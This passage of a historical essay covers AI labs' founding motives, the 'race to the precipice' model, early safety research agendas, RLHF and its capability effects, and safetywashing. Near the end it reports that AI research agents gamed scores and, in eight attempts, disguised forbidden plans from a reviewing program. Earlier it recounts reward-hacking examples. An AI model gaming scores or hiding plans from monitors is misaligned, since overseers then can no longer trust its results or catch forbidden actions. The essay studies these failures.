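Hassabis, by contrast, often summed up DeepMind's mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. This summary expresses curiosity and ambition and promises great benefits, but it does not mention danger. The founders showed concern about risk more clearly when they sold the company to Google in 2014. The press reported that they had made an ethics board part of the deal. Asking for one could have lost them the sale or lowered the price, so the request is better evidence of concern than a mission statement.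 Google did not disclose who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it ever stopped or changed a project.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

OpenAI's founding is much better documented, because a lawsuit between its founders made many of their emails public. Elon Musk, who had helped to start and fund OpenAI, accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), a jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict did not settle whether the founders had been sincere. OpenAI also published some of the founders' emails in its own defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts the emails from both sources in order.

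The emails were written without hindsight, and most of the writers probably did not expect strangers to read them. But each side selected messages that it hoped would help its case, and the published versions have names and whole paragraphs blacked out. The founders were also trying to persuade one another, especially Musk, whose money they needed.

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the argument for the laboratory in the first message, which he sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether people could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He wanted the researchers' financial reward to be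 unconnected to what they built, which would reduce the conflict between their pay and their judgement. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

The founders' greatest fear was about who would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* attributes that phrase to Musk, but it comes from Sutskever and Brockman's email to him. They used it to object to Musk himself. They wrote that the company structure under negotiation would let him become a dictator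 if he chose, and that although he said he did not want to control an AGI, the talks had shown that control was extremely important to him.

OpenAI publicly argued that openness helped make its work safe, because spreading the technology widely would keep any one person from dominating it. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted told Musk that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever, replying to his colleagues, partly agreed. He wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Meanwhile, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". In March Brockman told a journalist, more mildly, that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology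 immediately, but he did not mention recruitment.

The emails also show how far concern about risk could compete with pay. OpenAI's draft announcement in December 2015 described the pay as low compared with what others would offer. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff large counteroffers, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated them all, but that the raise would be a good signal. By February the founding staff earned $275,000 plus a small share in Y Combinator's companies. Brockman wrote that one of them had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory, and that DeepMind had offered a second man $250,000 in total. If the Facebook offer was real, the first man gave up a great deal of money to join, while the second may have given up none. As with the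 biologists who took lower salaries for the right to publish, the sacrifice doesn't reveal its motive, because joining the founding team of a famous laboratory also serves ambition.

In the same email of September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return" two or three years later drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough. They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who don't think safety is an issue "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Sutskever and Brockman said they had not thought seriously about success because doing so had seemed "hubristic". After two years of working with Altman on the project, they also asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

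By then the founders expected the work to become very expensive. In July 2017 Sutskever said that to build safe AGI, OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year, increase its graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, and grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. Donations looked too small to pay for this. OpenAI later pointed to a November 2015 email in which Musk himself had doubted the nonprofit structure and suggested an ordinary company beside it. So the founders' decision to seek investors followed from their belief that a safety-minded laboratory had to lead. It also made possible the wealth that Sutskever and Brockman had just said was distorting their judgement.

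### Anthropic's account of its split from OpenAI

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* says that seven of OpenAI's leaders formed it. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and became Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that his group believed models would keep improving as developers added computing power. They also believed that scaling alone was not enough, and that someone had to work on making the models safe and giving them good values. He has said that arguing with someone else's vision for a company is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

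This account comes from the people who left, and it makes them look principled. It fits the fact that they gave up senior posts at a leading laboratory, but the rewards of founding a company can outweigh that loss. The account also does not explain why people worried chiefly about speed would start another developer of large models. To justify that, they needed the argument Altman had made in 2015, with OpenAI now among the rivals.

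### The argument premise by premise

The argument has four premises, all of which have to hold and each of which is open to dispute. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the founders do. A careful builder makes disaster less likely than a careless one. A laboratory has to be among the leaders to influence how the technology turns out. The extra competition that the new laboratory creates does less harm than its carefulness does good.

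Altman's first email to Musk rests on the claim that nobody can stop humanity from developing AI. Stopping AI altogether is harder than delaying it, so even if the claim is true, people might still be able to delay it. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research is behind, but an argument that compares only "Google builds it" with "we build it" leaves out the possibility that Google builds it later.

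A laboratory that worries about risk needs more than good intentions to build AI more safely than its rivals. It has to know something useful that they don't, or be willing to do something useful that they won't. Legg could point out that people learn how to make a machine safe partly by building it. Yudkowsky's answer was that sincere people who lack the necessary knowledge will fail in the same way as careless ones. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he believed that, he would have greatly overestimated the advantage of having a careful laboratory win.

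The third premise is clearest in Sutskever's list of requirements. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, reasoned from it that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. If it went on publishing its research anyway, he wrote, it might "be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and run it at a larger scale. Coming second could therefore be worse than not entering. People can also have influence without training the largest models, for example by advising governments or doing safety research in a university, but they depend on the laboratories for access to the systems.

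The founders said least about the cost of competition. In the unredacted emails from 2015 to early 2018 nobody estimates how much faster or less careful DeepMind might become because OpenAI existed. An inequality shows why the omission matters. Let q be the chance of disaster if a careless leader builds powerful AI, and p the lower chance if the careful newcomer builds it. Let r be the chance that the newcomer displaces the careless leader, and d the risk that its entry adds by making everyone race faster. Without the newcomer the risk is q. With it, the risk is (1 − r)q + rp + d. Entry lowers the total only if

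r(q − p) > d.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that r = 0.25, q = 0.20 and p = 0.12. The careful laboratory cuts the risk by 8 percentage points if it wins, but it has only a 25% chance of winning, so the expected reduction is 2 points. If the faster race adds 1 point (d = 0.01), the total risk falls from 20% to 19%, and the founders were right to enter. If it adds 3 points (d = 0.03), the total rises to 21%, and the founders made things worse even though their laboratory was more careful than its rival.

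A founder knows her own carefulness best, but it therefore does little to determine whether her taking part lowers the risk. She also has to know how likely she is to win and how her rivals will react. The calculation also assumes that the careless leader would certainly have built the machine without her. If there were instead a one in ten chance that nobody would have built it, the risk without her would be 18%. That is the same as the risk with her before counting any effect of the race, so she would no longer reduce the risk at all.

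The difference between q and p also looks smaller given who the careless leader was. For OpenAI it was DeepMind, one of whose founders had called AI the greatest risk of the century. For Anthropic it included OpenAI, whose founders had set it up for the sake of safety. OpenAI's founders could answer that they feared both an accident and Google's power over the technology. But then q and p must also cover the danger of a dictatorship, and by September 2017 two of the founders thought their own laboratory might produce one.

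### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI was founded, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented a mathematical model of how competition might affect safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

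A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. It also adds a risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and teams take full precautions if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise. With μ = 1 and e = 1,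 it is one half for two teams and four fifths for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. In the fully informed case, the leading team wins, but its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. If the second team stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It stops trying to overtake when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which happens when s = Δ/e. The leader can therefore be careful when it is far ahead, but takes great risks when a rival is close behind.

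Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2, when capability varies twice as much as safety does.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone's capability is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the outcome safer, and so does a larger μ, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. Adding teams usually makes the outcome more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

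The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, a race is never safer than when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that cannot tell whether it is behind has less reason to take risks. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, because people knew their own resources but not how hard AI was. By 2017 that was less true of OpenAI. Sutskever had decided that computing power limited progress, and he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000. A race in which teams estimate each other's computing power is closer to the right-hand column of the table.

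The model suggests that d, the harm done by entering, depends strongly on how the teams feel about each other. When a third team joins two others in the no-information case with μ = 2, the risk stays at zero if enmity, e, is 0.5 but jumps from zero to 33% if e = 1. OpenAI's founders wrote of DeepMind "planning to go to war" over staff and of an AGI dictatorship, which suggests that their enmity was not low.

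The model is much less informative about the founders' main claim. Its teams all have the same values, so none is more careful than another by conviction. A more careful team can be added by giving it no enmity, in which case it takes full precautions, and these slow it down. Against a single rival with s = 0.4, it wins only if it is ahead by more than 0.6 in capability, which at μ = 2 happens about a quarter of the time. A laboratory that is careful enough to make a difference may therefore struggle to stay in front, and one that cuts its precautions to stay in front reduces q − p. All this assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which is often false in practice, since customers also want systems that do what they ask.

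### A convenient belief and a race that causes itself

The argument is suspiciously convenient for AI researchers. If it is right, people who are curious about intelligence and would like to be the first to build it have a duty to do so, and a reason to raise a lot of money. Carl Shulman, one of the three who built the race model, made a careful version of this objection in 2008, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. He did not think it wrong in principle to cut back on precautions because a more reckless rival might win, but he wrote that the reasoning goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. Yudkowsky says he did this himself, building careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, which he had already planned to do.

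OpenAI's founders could reply that some of them had given up much higher pay, that they had written down their worries from the start, and that a convenient belief can still be true. These are fair points, and the email in which Sutskever and Brockman admit to thinking about money shows some willingness to examine themselves. But sincerity doesn't protect against this kind of bias. A founder who honestly overestimates her chance of winning and underestimates her effect on rivals will start a laboratory when she shouldn't, and confident people are the most likely to start one. If twenty groups consider it and only the two most optimistic go ahead, those two are probably the ones that misjudged the decision.

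The other objection is that the founders partly created the race themselves. Each time somebody acts on the belief that "someone will build it", the belief becomes more likely to be true. OpenAI's launch led Altman to expect a bidding war with DeepMind, and by January 2018 Musk was telling his colleagues that they faced "certain failure relative to Google" without immediate and dramatic action. News of China's AI plans in July 2017 prompted Brockman to outline a path from nonprofit to company to government project. Legg had warned in 2011 that worry could start an arms race, although he had expected it to begin with secret panic in large companies and governments, whereas OpenAI was a nonprofit that announced itself to the press.

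The founders mainly answered that the race had already begun. Google had bought DeepMind before OpenAI began, and it had far more money and computing power than any newcomer, so its researchers would probably have continued without a competitor. This supports the premise that someone would build powerful AI, but not the claim that a competitor would have no effect on how fast Google's researchers worked. Anthropic's leaders argue, more ambitiously, that a laboratory at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because customers, employees or governments come to expect them. If that happens, d could be negative, and entry would lower the risk even if the newcomer never won. That depends on how the rivals behave, which a laboratory's founders cannot settle in advance.

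OpenAI's founders also promised restraint. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". That April, OpenAI's public charter committed it to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first. In the race model's terms, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards some rivals. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified, and its founders had started it because they did not trust DeepMind.

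## How worry about AI became a research subject, 2016 to 2026

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI acted on their worry by starting laboratories. Few other researchers could do that, and in 2016 most had no obvious way to study the danger either. The best-known arguments were about machines far cleverer than people, which did not exist, so researchers could not run experiments on them.

### Turning a distant fear into experiments

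*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The researchers set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could lead to speculative and imprecise discussion.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (negative side effects). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision (reward hacking). People cannot check every decision about what to throw away, so it may learn the wrong rule from the few they do check (scalable oversight). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Habits learned in an office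 could be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

A year later, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, explained his reasons in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He thought the existing safety community discussed AGI too abstractly for anyone to act on, while most machine-learning researchers took AI safety to be about machines that malevolently attack their creators. He had worked on speech recognition and seen systems that understood American accents perfectly fail without warning on British or Indian ones. He found the idea of finding general principles to prevent such failures "super interesting", and very few people were working on it.

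Amodei was also curious about intelligence itself. He had studied the brain during his physics doctorate to understand intelligence, and moved to AI when building parts of it began to look like the better way to learn. The new agenda let people like him follow both their curiosity and their concern. They also had little to lose by joining. Amodei said that if the work turned out to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on AGI, he would be "pretty happy in that world". This made the agenda easier to join, but it also means that joining is weak evidence of concern.

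Amodei acknowledged a gap in the agenda. He thought powerful systems would almost certainly have some dangers of their own, but was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance.

### The vase, worked through

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The designer gives it, say, 10 points for delivering the box and takes off 1 point per second. The straight route takes 4 seconds and breaks the vase, for a score of 6. The route around the vase takes 6 seconds and scores 4. The robot takes the straight route because breaking the vase doesn't lower its score. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then have to think of sockets, walls and everything else in the room.

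Amodei and colleagues discuss a more general remedy, which is to penalise change. The robot's score becomes

task reward − λ · d(sₜ, s₀),

where s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sₜ is its state now, d measures the difference between them and λ sets the size of the penalty. Let the broken vase add 1 to d, and let λ be 3. The straight route now scores 3 and the way round still scores 4, so the robot goes round. (Moving the box also changes the room, but it does so equally on both routes.)

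This creates a new fault. If someone opens a window, the room moves further from s₀, so the robot can raise its score by stopping them. The designer can fix this by comparing the room with the state it would have reached if the robot had done nothing, since the window would then be open in both cases. But doing nothing is not always harmless, because a robot that suddenly goes passive while holding a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how d describes the room, since a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing.

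Each repair fails in a specific way that a student can investigate, which helps explain why the problem appeals to people who like puzzles. The 2016 paper suggested a first experiment in which an agent moves a block through a toy room with obstacles in new places each time, to see whether it learns to avoid them without being told. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the earlier paper a landmark, describes a similar test in a later set of simulated worlds, where the agent has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings irreversibly. To avoid harmful side effects in general, however, an agent would have to know how much everything around it matters compared with its task, and no formula for distance provides that information.

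OpenAI soon had a real example of reward hacking from a program it trained on a boat-racing game, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. Amodei told Wiblin that the boat could earn the most points by circling in a small lagoon full of targets and never finishing the race. Wiener had described the same mistake in his bottle factory thought experiment, but researchers could now reproduce it and try to correct it.

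### Curiosity about what happens inside a model

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, attracts people who would do it for the puzzle alone. Chris Olah, who wrote the 2016 paper with Amodei, is one of its best-known researchers. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compares neural networks to an alien organism that has landed on Earth with remarkable abilities. "Everybody would be falling over themselves to figure out how", he says, without mentioning danger.

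Olah also has a safety argument, which *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) summarised on a forum for alignment researchers. In the comments, Olah confirmed the summary but gave much of the credit to a separate group of researchers around Distill, an online journal. He added that not everyone in that group would agree with him about safety. So people who disagreed about the danger were doing closely related work, which suggests that curiosity was enough motivation for some of them.

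The same discussion also covered whether understanding models would help people build more powerful ones. Olah thought safety would benefit well before capabilities did, because trial and error was so far ahead of deliberate design. His best example of a capability gain was a way to remove checkerboard patterns from generated images. A commenter known as Raemon worried that partial understanding could be more dangerous than none, if it let people build stronger systems but not control them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that engineers in every field make things that work by understanding them, so the objection needs special assumptions. His reply is persuasive where people can learn from failures, but he accepted that it would be less reliable if AI improved suddenly.

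Researchers who were curious about interpretability also had to consider their careers. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, judged that interpretability still offered an enterprising machine-learning researcher too little reward for the effort, compared with other work.

### What 97 researchers told Vael Gates

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The researchers were divided over two arguments that each of them heard. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

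Gates also asked 55 of them whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were potentially interested. Those who declined often said that it was not their problem, that they lacked the right skills, or that they wanted to see examples in current systems first. True interest was probably lower than 16 in 55, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments.

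Believing that AGI would happen at all was almost a precondition for interest in working on alignment, and people who expected it sooner were more interested. Academics were slightly more willing than researchers in industry. Those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the two arguments (a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), but accepting the arguments did not reliably go with wanting to work on alignment. Gates concluded that people had taken the question as a practical one, about whether they were free to take on a project close to their own research. Nearly all of those who were potentially interested said they would have to learn more, or needed a more specific research question or some incentive. Six years after *Concrete Problems*, the lack of a suitable problem was still holding back people who found the worry reasonable. The correlations are tentative because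 Gates checked many of them without adjusting for those that appear by chance.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new at work. None of those 12 had said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment, so stated interest was a poor guide to who would act, though some of them may not have been asked.

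The 51% figure is hard to interpret. The question allowed only yes or no, so someone who had become less worried could also truthfully answer yes. The interviewer, who hoped to draw people into alignment research, asked the question, and some may have said yes out of politeness. Gates had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed, and people are bad at identifying what changed their minds. A stronger test would compare what researchers with and without interviews published over the next few years. But the replies predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so its success can't explain them.

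### Learning from human feedback

ChatGPT depended on a technique that safety researchers had developed. Paul Christiano, Amodei and a colleague at OpenAI, with three people from DeepMind including Shane Legg, described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in June 2017. They were trying to solve two of the concrete problems, reward hacking and oversight. Designers can easily write down what counts as winning at chess, but not what counts as a good conversation. If they use a simplified rule instead, a system can score well without doing what they intended, as the boat in the lagoon did.

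Their method replaced the written rule with a learned one. The agent begins by acting at random and shows a person two short video clips of its behaviour. The person picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict such choices by giving each clip a total score, R, and treating the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B as

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

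If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the reward model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. If the person chooses B, training raises B's score relative to A's. Meanwhile, the agent learns to earn high scores from the reward model and produces new clips for the person to compare. Amodei told Wiblin that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after a person had clicked for about half an hour, and that Atari games took a few thousand judgements.

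He said this would help safety by making goals easier to specify, and would also let researchers train systems on tasks for which nobody could write the rule. In the same interview he said that his work was not meant to slow AI down, and that "if anything maybe it accelerates progress a little bit". He therefore foresaw the capability gain, though he expected it to be small.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which was trained in much the same way, became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

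Christiano defended the research in an essay in January 2023. He argued that feedback training was the simplest approach to alignment that might work, and that researchers needed it before they could make progress on harder cases, such as tasks whose results people can't judge. He thought it had done little to speed up AI, because imitating good human answers worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and other developers would have adopted feedback training anyway as it became more useful. He thought that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate the models for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

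His critics answered that he was looking at the wrong effect. However much the method added to a model's abilities, it helped make the model something the public wanted to use, and ChatGPT's success then brought money and competitors into the field.

Both sides could be right about the part they emphasise, because a technique can add little to a model's knowledge and still determine when it becomes a product. The harm depends on how much longer a comparable chatbot would have taken without the 2017 work. A few weeks' delay would have made little difference, but with a two-year delay, safety researchers would have had that much more time to prepare while fewer companies were competing. Nobody can observe how long the delay would have been, and the inventors' sincerity doesn't help to estimate it.

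### The safetywashing study

If one safety technique also improved capabilities, others might be doing the same unnoticed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They used the term to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

They began with the scores of a few dozen language models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. Each model's value on this combination was its capability score. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two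 rankings. Identical rankings have a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones 0% and opposite ones −100%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

The table shows some of the results for chat models. A higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
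|---|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
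| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the answer the user wants | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, without doing any specific safety work. The preference benchmark matters for the dispute about feedback because, by this measure, getting models to give answers people like is hard to distinguish from making them more capable. Some problems, listed lower in the table, get worse as models improve, so ordinary progress will not solve them.

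The method compares different models, so it cannot show whether a technique makes one particular model safer. Raising a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its other abilities is still an achievement, even if the score and those abilities rise together across other models. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could hold the model constant, but say that researchers have tended to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They are less fair to oversight research, which uses hard question sets such as QuALITY to study how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, and not only to measure the model's own accuracy. Bias doesn't seem to have driven the results, though, since Dan Hendrycks, the study's senior author, had led the team that made ETHICS, one of the benchmarks that came out badly.

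The study suggests three ways capability work gets labelled as safety work. Research by a well-known safety team counts as safety research by default, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe their work in the terms that funders favour. In 2017 many of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI supported safety work but doubted that anyone could do anything concrete yet. By 2024 the label could bring money and a good reputation, so claiming to work on safety had become weaker evidence of concern about risk.

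Mislabelling also makes it hard to say how large the field is. Amodei counted three or four people doing technical safety work among OpenAI's roughly 55 staff in July 2017. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory later estimated that about 2% of AI research articles published from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. That estimate excludes the growth since ChatGPT and unpublished company research, and a stricter or looser definition of safety would change it considerably.

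### Present harms and existential risk

Researchers also disagree about which harms deserve attention. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms from existing systems, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The AI safety community formed around alignment and existential risk. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) call these the two dominant and divisive camps of a field whose members share a concern about AI's effects on people.

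One incident shows how the two approaches differ. Google's photo software once labelled a picture of a black person as a gorilla. Amodei explained it to Wiblin as distributional shift. Most of the people in the training photos were white, and the system did not flag the picture as unfamiliar. He expected that an AGI trained in a simulation might fail in the same way in the real world. An ethics researcher would more likely ask who chose the photos and why nobody tested the product on the people it was likely to insult. Both accounts are correct, but the first leads to research on how models handle uncertainty, and the second to changes in how companies hire, test and answer for their products.

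Those who put present harms first can point to identifiable victims and check whether a remedy works. They also fear that talk of extinction draws money and political attention away from those victims. Those who put existential risk first answer that nobody could learn from an extinction afterwards, so the lack of past cases is no reason to wait. The two groups conflict most over money and attention and least over techniques, since a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs would help with both kinds of harm.

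Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied where the safety community's convictions come from. They describe a close-knit group shaped by effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and by a moral focus on the far future. The group sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. For example, the second half of Amodei's interview is about how to get a job in AI safety, and Gates wrote up the 97 interviews partly as advice on whom to recruit. Bo and colleagues cite Ahmed's work among criticisms that the community's close ties make the field too uniform and exclude outsiders.

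If Ahmed and colleagues are right, researchers are concerned partly because their community selects for concern, teaches it and funds it, so a survey of safety researchers will find that it is widespread. That doesn't make the concern mistaken. People in AI ethics also have their own conferences and learn from one another what to worry about.

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose findings Bo and colleagues summarise, identify four ways the camps deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in which each keeps to its own area, and "critical bridging". They argue for the last and want more places where the two sides can talk productively.

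Researchers who share a concern about AI do not always use the same methods. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, recruited mainly through a conference that both camps attend, and interviewed 17 of them. Most agreed that studies of how AI affects actual people are valuable, but technical researchers valued them less than the others did and worked less often with other disciplines. Participants blamed a lack of time, money and access to subjects, as well as the preferences of mentors and institutions. The survey probably understates the divide, because people who avoid the other camp are less likely to attend a joint conference or answer such a survey.

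### When a program does the research

Since 2016, safety researchers have tried to turn their worries into problems whose solutions can be clearly scored. AI systems can now work on such problems themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, to correct in small open models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked.

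Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the results. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the result on another benchmark the agents had never seen.

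The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. In a separate, more informative comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents still relied on earlier human work, since their methods mostly followed the dominant approach in the published literature.

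The human researchers cost $150 an hour and each agent about $4. Progress on faults that people can already measure may soon depend less on how many people find the work interesting and more on who pays for the computing. The researchers Gates interviewed wanted specific technical problems close to their existing skills, which are the problems the agents handle best. The study proposes that people choose or build the benchmarks and refine the most promising methods. When a fault is new, rare or hard to judge, the agents have nothing to work towards, so people would be left with the vaguer questions that many researchers had avoided.

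People would also have to keep checking the agents. The study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts was included in the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

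## Asking researchers to foresee harm: ethics review and publication rules, 2018 to 2026

Most AI researchers do not work on safety, but their results can still cause harm. From 2018, some computer scientists tried to make all their colleagues consider such harm, first as a condition of publishing a paper and then as a condition of receiving a grant. People who want researchers to govern themselves often cite a meeting that molecular biologists held in 1975.

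### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA in bacteria. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. After a conference in June 1973, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll wrote a public letter about the danger. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one such experiment, then led a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* lists the committee's three recommendations: a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, and an international meeting.

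The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked researchers not to put genes for toxins, genes for new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt.

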